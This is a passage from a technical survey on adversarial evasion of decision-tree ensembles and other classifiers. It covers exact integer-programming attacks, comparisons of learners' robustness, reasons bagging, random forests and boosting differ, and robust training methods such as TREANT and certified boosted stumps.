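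The proof turns each clause into a small tree, where a feature above 0.5 stands for "true" and one below for "false". The tree outputs 1 if its clause holds and minus the total number of clauses if it fails. With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies all of them gets a total score of 13. If one clause fails, the total is at most 12 − 13 = −1. Finding an input with a positive score is therefore the same as solving the puzzle.

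Finding any input with the opposite label is already hard, so the difficulty doesn't depend on how the attacker measures distance. But the proof concerns only the worst case, and ensembles trained on real data may be easier to attack. Even an ensemble that is hard to attack may not be robust, because an evading input can be very close to the original input and still take a long time to find.

### Turning the attack into an integer program

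Kantchelian and colleagues express the search as a mixed integer linear program, which minimises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Companies use such programs for scheduling and logistics, so good general-purpose solvers already exist.

The example is a single tree with four leaves and two features, x₀ and x₁. The tree first tests whether x₀ is below 2. If it is, the tree then tests whether x₀ is below 1; otherwise, it tests whether x₁ is below 1. The original input, (0, 3), has a negative score, which the attack must raise to zero or more.

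| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Score | Smallest change from (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₀ below 1 | −2 | none (the input starts here) |
| 2 | x₀ from 1 to just below 2 | 1 | raise x₀ by 1 |
| 3 | x₀ at least 2, x₁ below 1 | −1 | raise x₀ by 2 and lower x₁ by slightly more than 2 |
| 4 | x₀ at least 2, x₁ at least 1 | 2 | raise x₀ by 2 |

The program has a variable for each test, equal to 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. Call these p₀ for "x₀ below 2", p₁ for "x₀ below 1" and p₂ for "x₁ below 1". It also has a variable for each leaf, l₁ to l₄, equal to 1 if the input ends there. The restrictions do three jobs:

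- **Keep the tests consistent.** A number below 1 is also below 2, so p₁ ≤ p₀.
- **Match the tests to one leaf.** The four leaf variables add up to 1. Leaves 1 and 2 lie on the branch where x₀ is below 2, so l₁ + l₂ = p₀. Similar restrictions apply to the other tests.
- **Change the label.** The total score must not stay negative, so −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0.

The solver then minimises the distance, which for L0 is 1 − p₁ + p₂. This adds 1 if x₀ leaves its original interval and 1 if x₁ does. The minimum is 1, reached by moving x₀ to 1. The program doesn't need to store exact feature values, because every value between two neighbouring thresholds gives the same output. Within an interval, the edge closest to the original value always gives the smallest distance.

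More trees add more variables to the program, although trees that share a test share its variable. The score restriction adds up the values of the chosen leaves across all the trees. The size of the program grows only in proportion to the ensemble, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. The program can also include limits on the attacker. For example, if several binary features record which protocol a connection uses, one more equation can require that exactly one of them be 1.

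### Seven classifiers on two digits

Kantchelian and colleagues used the program to compare tree ensembles with other learners at telling the digits 2 and 6 apart. They trained the learners on 11,876 images of 784 pixels each, then measured the size of the change needed to evade each learner on 100 test images, under all four distances.

| Classifier | Errors on unaltered digits | Attack |
|---|---|---|
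| Boosted trees | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest | 0.20% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Convex polytope machine | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.25% | approximate |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | approximate |

The convex polytope machine has 30 linear classifiers for each class. It picks the class whose classifiers produce the highest score, so its boundary consists of many flat pieces at arbitrary angles.

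The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to evade under every distance measure, and tiny L1 or L2 changes were enough. The support vector machine appeared the hardest. The network and the polytope machine were about equally hard to evade despite their different designs. The two logistic regressions had the same error rate, but the one with the L1 penalty was much easier to evade. An L1 penalty pushes many weights to zero, leaving a few pixels with heavy weights.

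This is evidence against the idea that trees are robust because they have no slope, but it doesn't settle the whole ranking. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked the network and the support vector machine with slope-following searches, plus a feature-by-feature search for L0, so the changes they report are upper bounds on the smallest change that would evade each model. The true minimum could be smaller, and in principle small enough to make one of these models easier to evade than the tree ensembles.

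The comparison of the tree ensembles with the two linear models and the polytope machine doesn't have this problem, because all five were tested with exact attacks. On this task, the tree ensembles were easier to evade than a plain logistic regression, which made at least six times as many errors on unaltered digits. Weak attacks can't explain that result or the gap between the two logistic regressions.

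The support vector machine's lead is less certain. Yadav and colleagues later checked Gaussian-kernel support vector machines for gradient masking, and they passed, but no one has confirmed the lead with an exact attack. Yadav and colleagues point out that kernel machines' curved boundaries make certified bounds hard to obtain.

Two digits are also a narrow test. The background of each image is uniformly black, so a tree can separate background from ink with a threshold barely above zero, which a tiny change could cross. This would help explain why such small changes were enough, and it may not happen with features whose values are more spread out.

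### When the exact attack reverses the order

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) tests the fifth view most directly, because it runs both a general attack and an exact attack on the same two learners. The exact attack works on classifiers that divide the input space into flat-sided regions and give every point in a region the same label. For a tree, the regions are its boxes. For a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only the closest training example, each example has a region containing all the points closest to it. The attack finds the point nearest to the original input in every region with a different label from that input, and keeps the closest of these points.

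The general attack, which Chen and colleagues also used, was a distance-based method that needs only the classifier's labels. The table gives the average L-infinity change each attack needed on 100 correctly classified inputs, with features scaled from 0 to 1. A higher number makes the classifier look harder to evade.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbour, general attack | Tree, general attack | Nearest neighbour, exact attack | Tree, exact attack |
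|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.336 | 0.139 | 0.151 | 0.070 |
| Cancer | 0.364 | 0.334 | 0.137 | 0.255 |
| Forest cover | 0.199 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.051 |
| Diabetes | 0.112 | 0.133 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| Clothing, classes 0 and 6 | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.029 | 0.079 |
| Clothing, classes 3 and 5 | 0.244 | 0.185 | 0.075 | 0.115 |
| Fourclass (artificial) | 0.124 | 0.197 | 0.090 | 0.137 |
| Half moons (artificial) | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.058 | 0.085 |
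| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.070 | 0.123 |

Nearest neighbour looked harder to evade than the tree on six of the nine datasets under the general attack, but the tree was harder to evade on seven under the exact attack. The order reversed on four datasets because the general attack overstated how hard nearest neighbour was to evade by a factor of 1.4 to 4.8, compared with 1.3 to 2.0 for the tree.

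Attacks designed for one learner could be just as misleading. For nearest neighbour, Yang and colleagues tried an earlier method that attacks a smoothed copy of the classifier, which, unlike the original, has a slope. The changes it found were 1.5 to 6.4 times as large as necessary. Papernot and colleagues' attack on trees made changes five times as large as necessary on the forest cover data, but only 15% larger than necessary on the half moons.

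The fifth view is therefore right that an attack can reverse a ranking. But on the median dataset, the difference between the learners grew under the exact attack, with the harder classifier 1.8 times as hard to evade as the easier one, compared with 1.3 times under the general attack. The general attack had understated the difference because it overstated how hard it was to evade the learner that was usually easier. The order still depends on the dataset. Nearest neighbour was twice as hard to evade as the tree on Australian credit, but less than half as hard on diabetes.

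Yang and colleagues could not run the exact attack on random forests, which have too many regions, so they searched only the regions containing the 100 closest training examples of another class. The general attack found smaller changes than this search on four of the nine datasets. Even with the better of the two results used for each dataset, the forest appeared harder to evade than the single tree on eight datasets. But the forest's figures are upper bounds on the smallest change needed to evade it, while the tree's are exact, so the difference may be partly or wholly due to the inexact attacks on the forest.

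### Closing in on the cost from both sides

When an exact attack takes too long, researchers can use an attack and a verifier to bound the size of the smallest change that evades a classifier. The attack gives an upper bound, and the verifier gives a lower bound by proving that no change below a certain size can work. Suppose the smallest change is between 0.05 and 0.08 for one classifier and between 0.10 and 0.30 for another. The second classifier is harder to evade, whatever the exact values are. If the first range went up to 0.12, the ranges would overlap and either classifier could be harder to evade.

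*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* computes lower bounds on the smallest change to an input that alters a large tree ensemble's prediction. It treats each leaf as a point and links two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If a set of leaves, one from each tree, are all linked to one another, some input can reach all of them, so the method can skip every other combination. With few features, it can check every reachable region in a reasonable time, and with more it can stop at a lower bound. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses the structure of the trees to find tighter upper bounds quickly under L1, L2 and L-infinity distance.

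The general-purpose solver was still running after a day on a boosted model that Kantchelian and colleagues had hardened against evasion. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that checking whether any evasion exists within a fixed budget is potentially much easier than finding the smallest one. It also notes that exact verification is generally possible for tree models but not for state-of-the-art neural networks.

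Using the best available attack on each learner can bias comparisons against trees, because it finds the smallest change that evades a tree ensemble but only an upper bound for a neural network, which may overstate how hard the network is to evade. Early comparisons that used slope-following attacks were biased in favor of trees.

### Tabular data

Recent comparisons on tabular data rarely use exact or certified bounds, and some show signs that the attack was not the strongest possible. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy under the strongest possible attack can't rise as the budget grows. In Yadav and colleagues' test on phishing websites, the accuracy of kernel ridge regression rose from 31.1% at a budget of 0.01 to 36.8% at 0.03.

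Part of the reason may be that Yadav and colleagues counted only records that satisfied the dataset's validity rules after the attack, and those records may differ between budgets. On the bank marketing data, the neural network's accuracy rose from 87.8% to 90.3% before the attack's final repair step. Gaps of a few points between learners in such a test mean little. Yadav and colleagues did not include tree models and list a comparison with them as future work.

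Zaro's 2026 study of network traffic is stronger evidence because an exact search largely confirmed its results for tree ensembles, which withstood large changes far better than two neural networks did. The networks faced only query-based attacks, but a stronger attack could only lower their figures. The trees' lead on this traffic is therefore real, at least for the changes that Zaro allowed.

Tree ensembles were thus extremely easy to evade on digits and almost impossible to evade on this traffic. Because exact methods support both findings, a poorly suited attack can't explain the contrast, though it can explain rankings based on transfer or on a single attack that works badly against one learner. The permitted changes are a more likely cause, since the digit attacker could change every pixel while the intruder could change only about half of the features.

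## Why bagging, random forests and boosting differ

Bagged trees, random forests and boosted trees can differ greatly in how easy they are to evade, even on the same data. On UNSW-NB15, Alhajjar and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find changes that got 99.65% of malicious connections past bagged trees and 99.74% past gradient boosting, but 31.28% past a random forest. The shape of the decision boundaries is unlikely to explain this gap by itself, because all three methods divide the input space into boxes and so have boundaries made of the same kind of axis-parallel pieces.

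Rajhans and Khawarev attribute XGBoost's sharp drop in accuracy under Square Attack to its stepped score. A random forest's score is also stepped, yet on the phishing data the forest kept more than twice as much accuracy as XGBoost.

Having many trees also adds little protection if one change affects most of them. Security researchers have argued that an ensemble is hard to evade because an attacker has to fool most of its members, but Biggio, Fumera and Roli point out that biometric systems that check several traits can still admit an impostor who fakes only one.

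### One feature and 100 trees

The UNSW-NB15 dataset has 196 features after processing. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample that contains about 63% of the distinct examples, and it compares all 196 features to choose the tree's first test. If one feature separates the classes much better than the others in the full data, it will usually do so in the resamples too, so most of the trees will start with it.

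If 90 of the trees test that feature first, an attacker who moves it past their thresholds sends the input down the other branch in all 90. Not all of these trees will change their vote, but if 51 of them now reach a benign leaf, the attacker wins the majority vote by changing one feature.

Each split in a random forest is chosen from a random subset of the features, and the size of that subset is often the square root of the total, which here is 14 out of 196. The strong feature therefore has a 1 in 14 chance of being in the subset for a given split, so it is available at the root of about 7 trees.

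| | Bagging | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Features on offer at each split | 196 | 14 |
| Trees that can start with the strong feature | 100 (90 do) | about 7 |
| Features to change to redirect 51 trees at the root | 1 | at least 8 |

The table may overstate the forest's safety because it counts only the first test in each tree. The algorithm draws 14 new candidate features at every split, so along a path of ten tests, the strong feature is a candidate at least once in about 52% of trees. Changing that feature may therefore redirect the input lower down in many trees that test a different feature first.

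The intruder in the network study could also change 23 features at once. In about 84 trees, at least one of those 23 will be among the 14 candidates at the root. If the changeable features are also the most informative, most of the trees could start with a feature the intruder controls. Random subsets protect best against an attacker who can change only a few features.

*Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) turns this protection into a guarantee. If an attacker can change at most b features, the method divides the features into 2b + 1 separate groups and trains one tree on each. The attacker can then affect at most b trees, which leaves a majority of b + 1 untouched. But if the attacker makes all b affected trees wrong, the vote is right only if every untouched tree is right, and each tree has few features. To withstand changes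 to any 23 of 196 features, the ensemble would need 47 trees with about four features each.

### Does this explain the network result?

The 100-tree example may explain the gap between bagging and the random forest on UNSW-NB15, but nobody has shown that it does. The single decision tree in the study had an evasion rate of 100% under the genetic search, almost the same as bagging, which is what we would expect if the bagged trees mostly repeated the single tree's tests.

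The same similarity suggests a competing explanation. Four models, including the single tree, guided the search, and both ensembles were tested on changes prepared against those four. If the bagged trees resembled the single tree more than the forest's trees did, the changes would have transferred better to bagging. Attacking each ensemble directly might have produced a much smaller gap.

The ensembles may also have differed in size. Alhajjar and colleagues give settings only for the four guiding models. In scikit-learn, the library they used, a bagging ensemble has ten trees by default, while a random forest has had 100 since late 2019.

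The results on the older dataset, NSL-KDD, support the explanation less well. Under the genetic search, the evasion rate was 56% for bagging and 46% for the forest, although bagging had missed fewer attacks before they were altered. Under the generative network's changes, the forest did worse, with an evasion rate of 86% compared with 62% for bagging, and hiding features at each split doesn't explain why.

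One could test this explanation by training the same forest several times, raising the number of features considered at each split from 14 to 196, and attacking each version directly. With all 196, the forest becomes ordinary bagging. If the explanation is right, evasion should get steadily easier as the number rises.

### The same contrast in linear classifiers

Experiments with linear spam filters come closer to such a test. Biggio, Fumera and Roli averaged linear classifiers in two ways, by bagging and by training each classifier on a random subset of the features. The second method resembles a random forest, except that each classifier keeps its own feature subset throughout.

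Suppose a single classifier gives a strong feature a weight of 4 and a weak one a weight of 1. Bagging leaves both features available in every resample, so their average weights stay close to 4 and 1. Now suppose each classifier is trained on a random half of the features. The strong feature gets a weight of 4 in half of the classifiers and 0 in the rest, for an average of 2. The weak feature might get a weight of 1 when it appears with the strong one, 3 when it appears without it, and 0 in the half of the classifiers trained without it. Its average is then still 1. The ratio between the average weights has fallen from 4 to 2, so an attacker gains relatively less from changing the strong feature.

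The experiments with words as features, described earlier, slightly favoured bagging. But the same researchers tested both methods on SpamAssassin, a widely used filter that adds up the weights of several hundred yes-or-no tests. They used 549 of these tests, only nine of which separated spam from legitimate email very well. Averaging over feature subsets almost always made this filter harder to evade, while bagging made little difference. Hiding features seems to help most when a few would otherwise dominate, which is also when bagged trees would be most likely to split first on the same feature.

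Averaging more classifiers generally made the weights more even. Smaller feature subsets also made them more even in SpamAssassin, but tended to make them less even in the word filters. Random subsets often lowered SpamAssassin's accuracy on unaltered email, sometimes by a lot.

SpamAssassin's developers had already made a similar trade by hand, setting default weights that were much more even than the ones training produced. This made the filter less accurate but harder to evade. Averaging over feature subsets resisted strong attacks as well as the default weights did.

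Deleting features can make evasion easier, as Zhang and colleagues warned in their work on feature selection. Hiding features from individual classifiers is different because the averaged filter still uses all 549 tests.

### Boosting adds up small corrections

Boosted ensembles add up their trees' leaf values instead of taking a vote, and a sigmoid turns the sum into a probability (*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, 2024). Because each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, large positive and negative values can nearly cancel.

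Suppose the positive contributions of 100 boosted trees add up to 5.0 for one malicious input, and the negative ones to −4.4. The sum is 0.6, which gives a 65% probability that the input is malicious. Four of the trees test the same feature, and changing it moves each of them from 0.1 to −0.1. The sum falls by 0.8 to −0.2, and the ensemble labels the input benign. In a forest where 90 of 100 trees vote "malicious", four changed votes would still leave 86, so the label would stay the same.

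Margins vary from input to input in both kinds of ensemble. An input with a boosted score of 6 would keep its label after 29 such changes, while one with a forest vote of 52 to 48 would flip after three. Boosting is therefore fragile in this way only if an attacker can cancel the scores of many inputs with a few changes to each.

The trees may also share features. Ordinary boosting lets every tree use every feature, so training can test an informative feature repeatedly, with slightly different thresholds. The boosted model that Kantchelian and colleagues attacked had 1,000 trees with up to 15 tests each, for a total of up to 15,000 tests on 784 pixels, or an average of about 19 per pixel. Training scaled each tree's correction down to 2% of its full size, so each tree had little effect on the prediction, but changing one pixel could alter the output of many trees at once.

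Their faster, approximate attack uses this. For each tree, it finds which leaves the input could reach if only one pixel changed, and how much the tree's contribution would change. It then adds up these effects across all trees, makes the most useful change, and repeats until the label flips.

### Forests and boosted trees under the same direct attack

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary random forests and boosted trees before testing its own training method. Unlike the network study, it attacked each ensemble directly. The attacker knows every tree and can make only changes from a fixed list. Each change has a weight, and the total weight cannot exceed a set limit.

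| Dataset | Records | Features | Two of the permitted changes, with costs | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 45,222 | 13 | lower the education level by one (20); add up to four working hours a week (100) | 120 |
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 12 | raise alcohol by 0.5 points if below 11% (20); cut volatile acidity by 0.1 g/L if above 0.25 g/L (30) | 120 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 24 | cut September's bill by 4,000 Taiwan dollars (10); raise the credit limit by 20,000 (10) | 60 |

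The attacker can repeat a change as long as its conditions hold. Half of the largest wine budget, 60 units, is enough to raise a wine from 9.5% to 11% alcohol in three steps. The attack tries one altered input for every region of the ensemble that the budget can reach, so it always finds the most damaging change, and a poor search could not have made either ensemble look robust.

Calzavara and colleagues tuned both ensembles, with at most 100 trees each, for accuracy on unaltered data. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if a classifier scores every positive case above every negative one and about 0.5 if it scores them at random. On the wine dataset, at half the largest attack budget, the area fell by 15.5% to 28.4% for the forest and by 25.8% to 40.6% for the boosted trees. The ranges overlap slightly, and the paper does not say what varies within each.

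The forest usually did better than the boosted trees on the other measures and datasets too, sometimes by a wide margin. But its advantage had limited practical use, because at half the budget both ensembles were close to guessing on wine. Calzavara and colleagues conclude that neither is reliable against an attacker.

Their "possible explanation" for the forest's advantage is that forests usually generalise better to new data. Boosted trees are more likely to overfit, and an altered input resembles a new input that differs slightly from the training examples. They did not test this, for example by checking whether the ensembles that overfitted most also had the largest drop in performance under attack.

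Good generalisation is not enough to make a classifier hard to evade. In the digit experiment, both tree ensembles were very easy to evade, although neither misclassified more than 0.25% of unaltered test digits. Kantchelian and colleagues had tuned the models on those same test digits, so the error rates are somewhat too low, but neither ensemble had an obvious problem with ordinary new digits. If one ensemble overfits and another does not, that could still explain why one is easier to evade.

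The spread of features across trees could explain the wine result just as well. If each split chooses from three of the 12 features, alcohol would be available at the root of about a quarter of the trees. But this explanation also has difficulty with the digits, where the forest was among the easiest models to evade even under L0 distance. L0 distance counts changed pixels, so an ensemble that spreads its tests across many pixels should be harder to evade.

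Boosted trees can also be more robust than forests. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports that, on a collection of fraud data, boosted trees had higher robust accuracy than forests but were less accurate on unaltered records. The boosted models varied widely, and only some appeared to trade accuracy for robustness. Each model's settings in that study were chosen partly for robustness, whereas Calzavara and colleagues chose theirs only for performance without an attacker, so which ensemble is more robust may depend on tuning as much as on the type of ensemble.

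On the corrected network traffic that Zaro used, both ensembles caught more than 99% of altered attacks, so the choice between them hardly mattered. Zaro had not expected either to catch so many.

### When a small increase flips the label twice

Adding up trees can also make a classifier's output jump one way and then back again as a single feature rises slightly. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls these reversals glitches and gives the example of an admissions model that rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

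They measure how abrupt a reversal is by comparing three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ only in one feature, with x in the middle. The output f must rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The size of the glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs:

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻|

If a score can change no faster than a rate L, a glitch can't be larger than L/2. A tree's score jumps at its thresholds, so this limit doesn't apply to trees.

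One glitch appeared in an XGBoost model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant. As a measure of indentations in the cell outlines rose from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, with everything else fixed, the predicted probability of malignancy fell from 80% to 29%, then rose to 71%. More indentations normally suggest cancer, and three oncologists confirmed that the drop was an anomaly. An attacker could exploit such a dip in a security classifier with a tiny change to one feature, but a slightly larger change would get them caught.

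A reversal needs at least two thresholds on the same feature. Both can be in one tree, although Chandra and colleagues state that they must belong to different trees. For example, while x₁ stays below 1, the four-leaf tree used earlier to illustrate the integer program scores −2, then 1, then −1 as x₀ rises past 1 and then 2. Larger ensembles provide many more pairs of thresholds. In a forest that averages 100 probabilities, one tree can move the result by at most one percentage point, so a large reversal requires the outputs of many trees to change together. Boosting has no such fixed limit per tree. But Chandra and colleagues searched only boosted models, so they do not show that forests have fewer glitches.

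Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every model they examined, but glitches account for only some of the ways to evade a boosted ensemble. Near test inputs for a web-spam model with 100 trees, they found 72 glitches and 125 cases in which a small change altered the label. For a model with 1,000 trees, they found 2,352 such cases and no glitches. They suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but have not yet tested this.

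## Whether a fragile learner can be made robust without replacing it

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for labelling the training examples correctly, but not for keeping its decision boundary away from them. If changing only the training makes a fragile learner hard to evade, its fragility comes more from the usual objective than from the type of learner. Mądry and colleagues made a neural network that classified handwritten digits hard to evade in this way. Researchers have also trained trees, naive Bayes, linear models and kernel machines to withstand an attacker, with more mixed results.

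### Splits that allow for an attacker

When an algorithm grows a tree, it scores each possible split by how well it separates the classes, often using information gain, the amount by which the split reduces entropy. This score doesn't depend on how close the training points are to the threshold, so a split can score perfectly even if a tiny change would move every point across it. Chen and colleagues instead assume that an attacker moves the points near the threshold to whichever side lowers the score most, and they choose the split with the best score after those moves.

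Suppose there are six training points, and an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.42 | 0.1 |
| Benign | 0.44 | 0.2 |
| Benign | 0.46 | 0.8 |
| Malicious | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| Malicious | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| Malicious | 0.58 | 1.0 |

| | Split feature 1 at 0.5 | Split feature 2 at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the correct side | 6 | 5 |
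| Information gain | 1 | 0.46 |
| Points the attacker can move across | 6 | 0 |
| Information gain after the worst moves | 0 | 0.46 |

Ordinary training splits on feature 1, but the attacker can push all six points to the same side of that threshold, so the split no longer separates them. Splitting on feature 2 puts one benign point on the wrong side, but no point is close enough to that threshold for the attacker to push it across, so feature 2 gets the better robust score.

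Twenty points near a threshold can be split between its two sides in about a million ways, and the algorithm has to score thousands of thresholds. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore check only four cases: leaving the points where they are, moving them all left, moving them all right, and swapping their sides. They use the lowest of the four scores.

The table shows some of their results. The evasion costs are average L-infinity distances found with an exact attack, on features scaled to between 0 and 1.

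| Model and data | Accuracy, ordinary → robust | Evasion cost, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree, diabetes | 74.7% → 68.8% | 0.060 → 0.203 |
| Boosted trees, diabetes | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.047 → 0.114 |
| Boosted trees, digits 2 and 6 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.064 → 0.315 |
| Random forest, digits 2 and 6 | 98.3% → 98.6% | 0.121 → 0.341 |
| Boosted trees, RNA sequences | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.054 |

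On the digits, the robust boosted trees were almost five times as hard to evade as the ordinary ones and nearly as accurate. They were also more than twice as hard to evade by L1 distance and four times as hard by L2, although they were trained against an L-infinity attacker. The robust trees had six levels and the ordinary ones four, but Chen and colleagues found on the full ten-digit task that changing the depth of ordinary trees did not make them nearly as hard to evade as the robust ones.

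These gains are large compared with some differences between learners. On diabetes data, robust splits made a single tree 3.4 times as hard to evade. In the exact comparison by Yang and colleagues, an ordinary tree was 2.4 times as hard to evade as nearest neighbour on a dataset of the same name. This comparison is rough because the two studies may have prepared the data differently.

The RNA result is much less encouraging. The error rate rose from 3.5% to 12%, while the size of the change needed for evasion increased only modestly. Chen and colleagues had trained those trees against changes of up to 0.2, yet an average change of 0.054 was enough to evade them. Choosing each split cautiously doesn't guarantee that the whole ensemble will withstand the changes it was trained for.

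### Adding altered examples in every boosting round

Three years earlier, Kantchelian and colleagues had tried to harden boosted trees by training them on altered images. Before adding each tree, they changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image, choosing the changes that most misled the ensemble built so far. They added the altered images to the training set with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds they generated about 11 million altered images, but used fewer than 24,000 images in any one round. They had to deepen the trees from four levels to six to reach an acceptable error rate, which was slightly lower than the original model's.

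The hardened model was the hardest to evade under L0 distance, but easier to evade than the original boosted trees under L1, L2 and L-infinity. The L0 result is less certain because the solver could not finish on the hardened model. It reported the smallest evasive changes it found within an hour, and smaller ones may exist. Finding smaller ones could only strengthen the results for the other three distances, because the smallest changes that evade the original model are known exactly.

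Chen and colleagues suggest that the method failed outside L0 because boosting never revises its earlier trees, so the fragile first trees remain in the final ensemble. Adversarial training of a neural network, by contrast, keeps adjusting every weight. This could explain why the model didn't improve, but not why it got worse. The deeper trees may have added thresholds close to ordinary pixel values, though nobody has tested this. An attacker who makes small changes to many pixels can exploit such thresholds, while one who changes a few pixels by any amount gains little from them.

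### Training for an attacker who sees the finished tree

Calzavara and colleagues point out that an algorithm for robust splits assumes a particular move by the attacker when it chooses each split, but the attacker works on the finished tree, where a different move may do more damage. Their method, TREANT, adds constraints to keep other moves from doing more damage than the assumed one.

One example is a tree that predicts numbers. Its seven training points have target values of −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the loss is the sum of squared errors. The first split sends the points with the three lowest targets left and the rest right, but the attacker can push the point with target 0 across the threshold.

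| Tree | Leaf values | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | −1 and 2 | 5 |
| TREANT's first split | −1.5 and 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Right leaf split again, no constraint | −1.5, 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
| Right leaf split again, with constraint | −1.5, 1.5 and 2 | 3 |

For the first split, TREANT chooses both leaf values together, counting the movable point at the leaf where its error is larger, which is the one on the right. Splitting that leaf again without a constraint gives the point a value of 1 there and an error of only 1. The attacker then does better to leave the point on the left, where its error is 1.5² = 2.25, so the total loss rises even though the new split was meant to reduce it. TREANT requires the point's error on the right to stay at 2.25 or more, so the attacker gains nothing by leaving it on the left.

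Calzavara and colleagues compared forests trained with TREANT to adversarial boosting and Chen and colleagues' robust trees. The attackers followed the rules and budgets described earlier. The table gives the area under the ROC curve at the largest budget, which each method also assumed in training.

| Data | Adversarial boosting | Chen and colleagues' trees | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
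| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit card default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

TREANT did best under attack on all three datasets and lost only a little performance when there was no attack. The trees of Chen and colleagues performed close to chance on two of them. Calzavara and colleagues blame the four-case shortcut and the lack of any protection against the attacker changing plans. Chen and colleagues' trees may also have done badly because their splits were designed for an attacker who can move every feature a fixed distance in either direction, while these attackers could change only certain features, mostly in one direction. The adversarial boosting in this comparison was trained on examples generated from the changes these attackers could make.

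### Boosted stumps with a guarantee

In *Provably robust boosted decision stumps and trees against adversarial attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) made the worst attack easy to calculate by using stumps, trees with a single test. Each stump depends on one feature, so an L-infinity attacker can choose the worst value of each feature separately.

Suppose the stumps that test feature 1 contribute 2 to the malicious score, and the attacker can lower this to −1. Those that test feature 2 contribute 1.5, which the attacker can lower to 0.5, and those that test feature 3 contribute 1, which the attacker can't change. The total score is 4.5, and the attacker can lower it only to −1 + 0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which is still positive, so no permitted change evades the classifier. Training can use this worst-case score directly when it chooses the next stump.

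*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compares this method with several others under L-infinity attacks. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the attack, and training times for the fraud data. Groot is a splitting rule that finds the best robust split exactly, without the four-case shortcut.

| Method | Fraud | Malware | Radar signals | Training time, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
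| Ordinary random forest | 77 → 10 | 58 → 41 | 92 → 83 | 0.3 seconds |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76 → 3 | 56 → 45 | 85 → 80 | 2.2 seconds |
| Forest with Groot splits | 77 → 76 | 59 → 58 | 94 → 92 | 2.5 seconds |
| Forest with Chen and colleagues' splits | 76 → 73 | 60 → 57 | 94 → 88 | 2.2 seconds |
| Boosted trees with Chen and colleagues' splits | 74 → 41 | 59 → 46 | 91 → 80 | 3.1 seconds |
| Certified boosted stumps | 78 → 78 | 60 → 60 | 92 → 90 | 47 minutes |
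| TREANT forest | did not finish | did not finish | 91 → 88 | did not finish |

On the fraud data, a different way of choosing splits raised a forest's robust accuracy from 10% to 76% without reducing its ordinary accuracy, and took only about two seconds longer. The boosted stumps did even better but took about 1,000 times as long to train as the Groot forest. The stumps were equally accurate before and after the attack, but this result needs the same caution as the bank marketing results because the stumps may nearly always predict the larger class. The study doesn't report how common each class was after resampling.

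TREANT's advantage did not carry over to these attacks. On a wine dataset with 178 records, its robust accuracy was 77%, compared with 86% for an ordinary forest. On German credit data, the figures were 66% and 70%. TREANT took 48 minutes to train on the 351 radar records and exceeded the study's 48-hour limit on the three largest datasets.

Robust training was not always necessary. On the wine, credit and census data, ordinary forests came within two percentage points of the best method, apparently because the researchers had chosen the forests' settings partly for robustness. The attack on those datasets was also too weak to produce large differences between the methods. Verifying the robustness of the Groot forests and those with Chen and colleagues' splits took 10 to 100 times as long as training them.

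### A naive Bayes filter that expects changes

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game. The spammer knows the naive Bayes filter and looks for the lowest-cost changes that will get each message through, but makes them only if the gain exceeds the cost. The new filter predicts these changes and calculates how likely they would be to produce each incoming message.

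Suppose half of all email is spam, and the filter looks for two words. The spammer can add "meeting" but can't do without "offer".

| Words in message | Spam, unaltered | Spam, altered | Legitimate email |
|---|---|---|---|
| "offer" only | 76% | 0% | 4% |
| "offer" and "meeting" | 4% | 80% | 6% |
| "meeting" only | 1% | 1% | 54% |
| neither | 19% | 19% | 36% |

The ordinary filter blocks only messages that contain "offer" without "meeting", because that is the only combination more common in spam than in legitimate email. The spammer therefore adds "meeting" to the spam that would be blocked, and the filter then blocks no spam. The new filter compares the altered spam with legitimate email and blocks messages that contain both words. It stops 80% of spam and wrongly blocks 6% of legitimate email, compared with 4% for the ordinary filter.

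This filter depends heavily on its model of the spammer. Under that model, no spammer would now send "offer" alone, so the filter accepts such messages. A spammer who hasn't heard about the trick and changes nothing gets 96% of spam through, compared with 24% under the ordinary filter.

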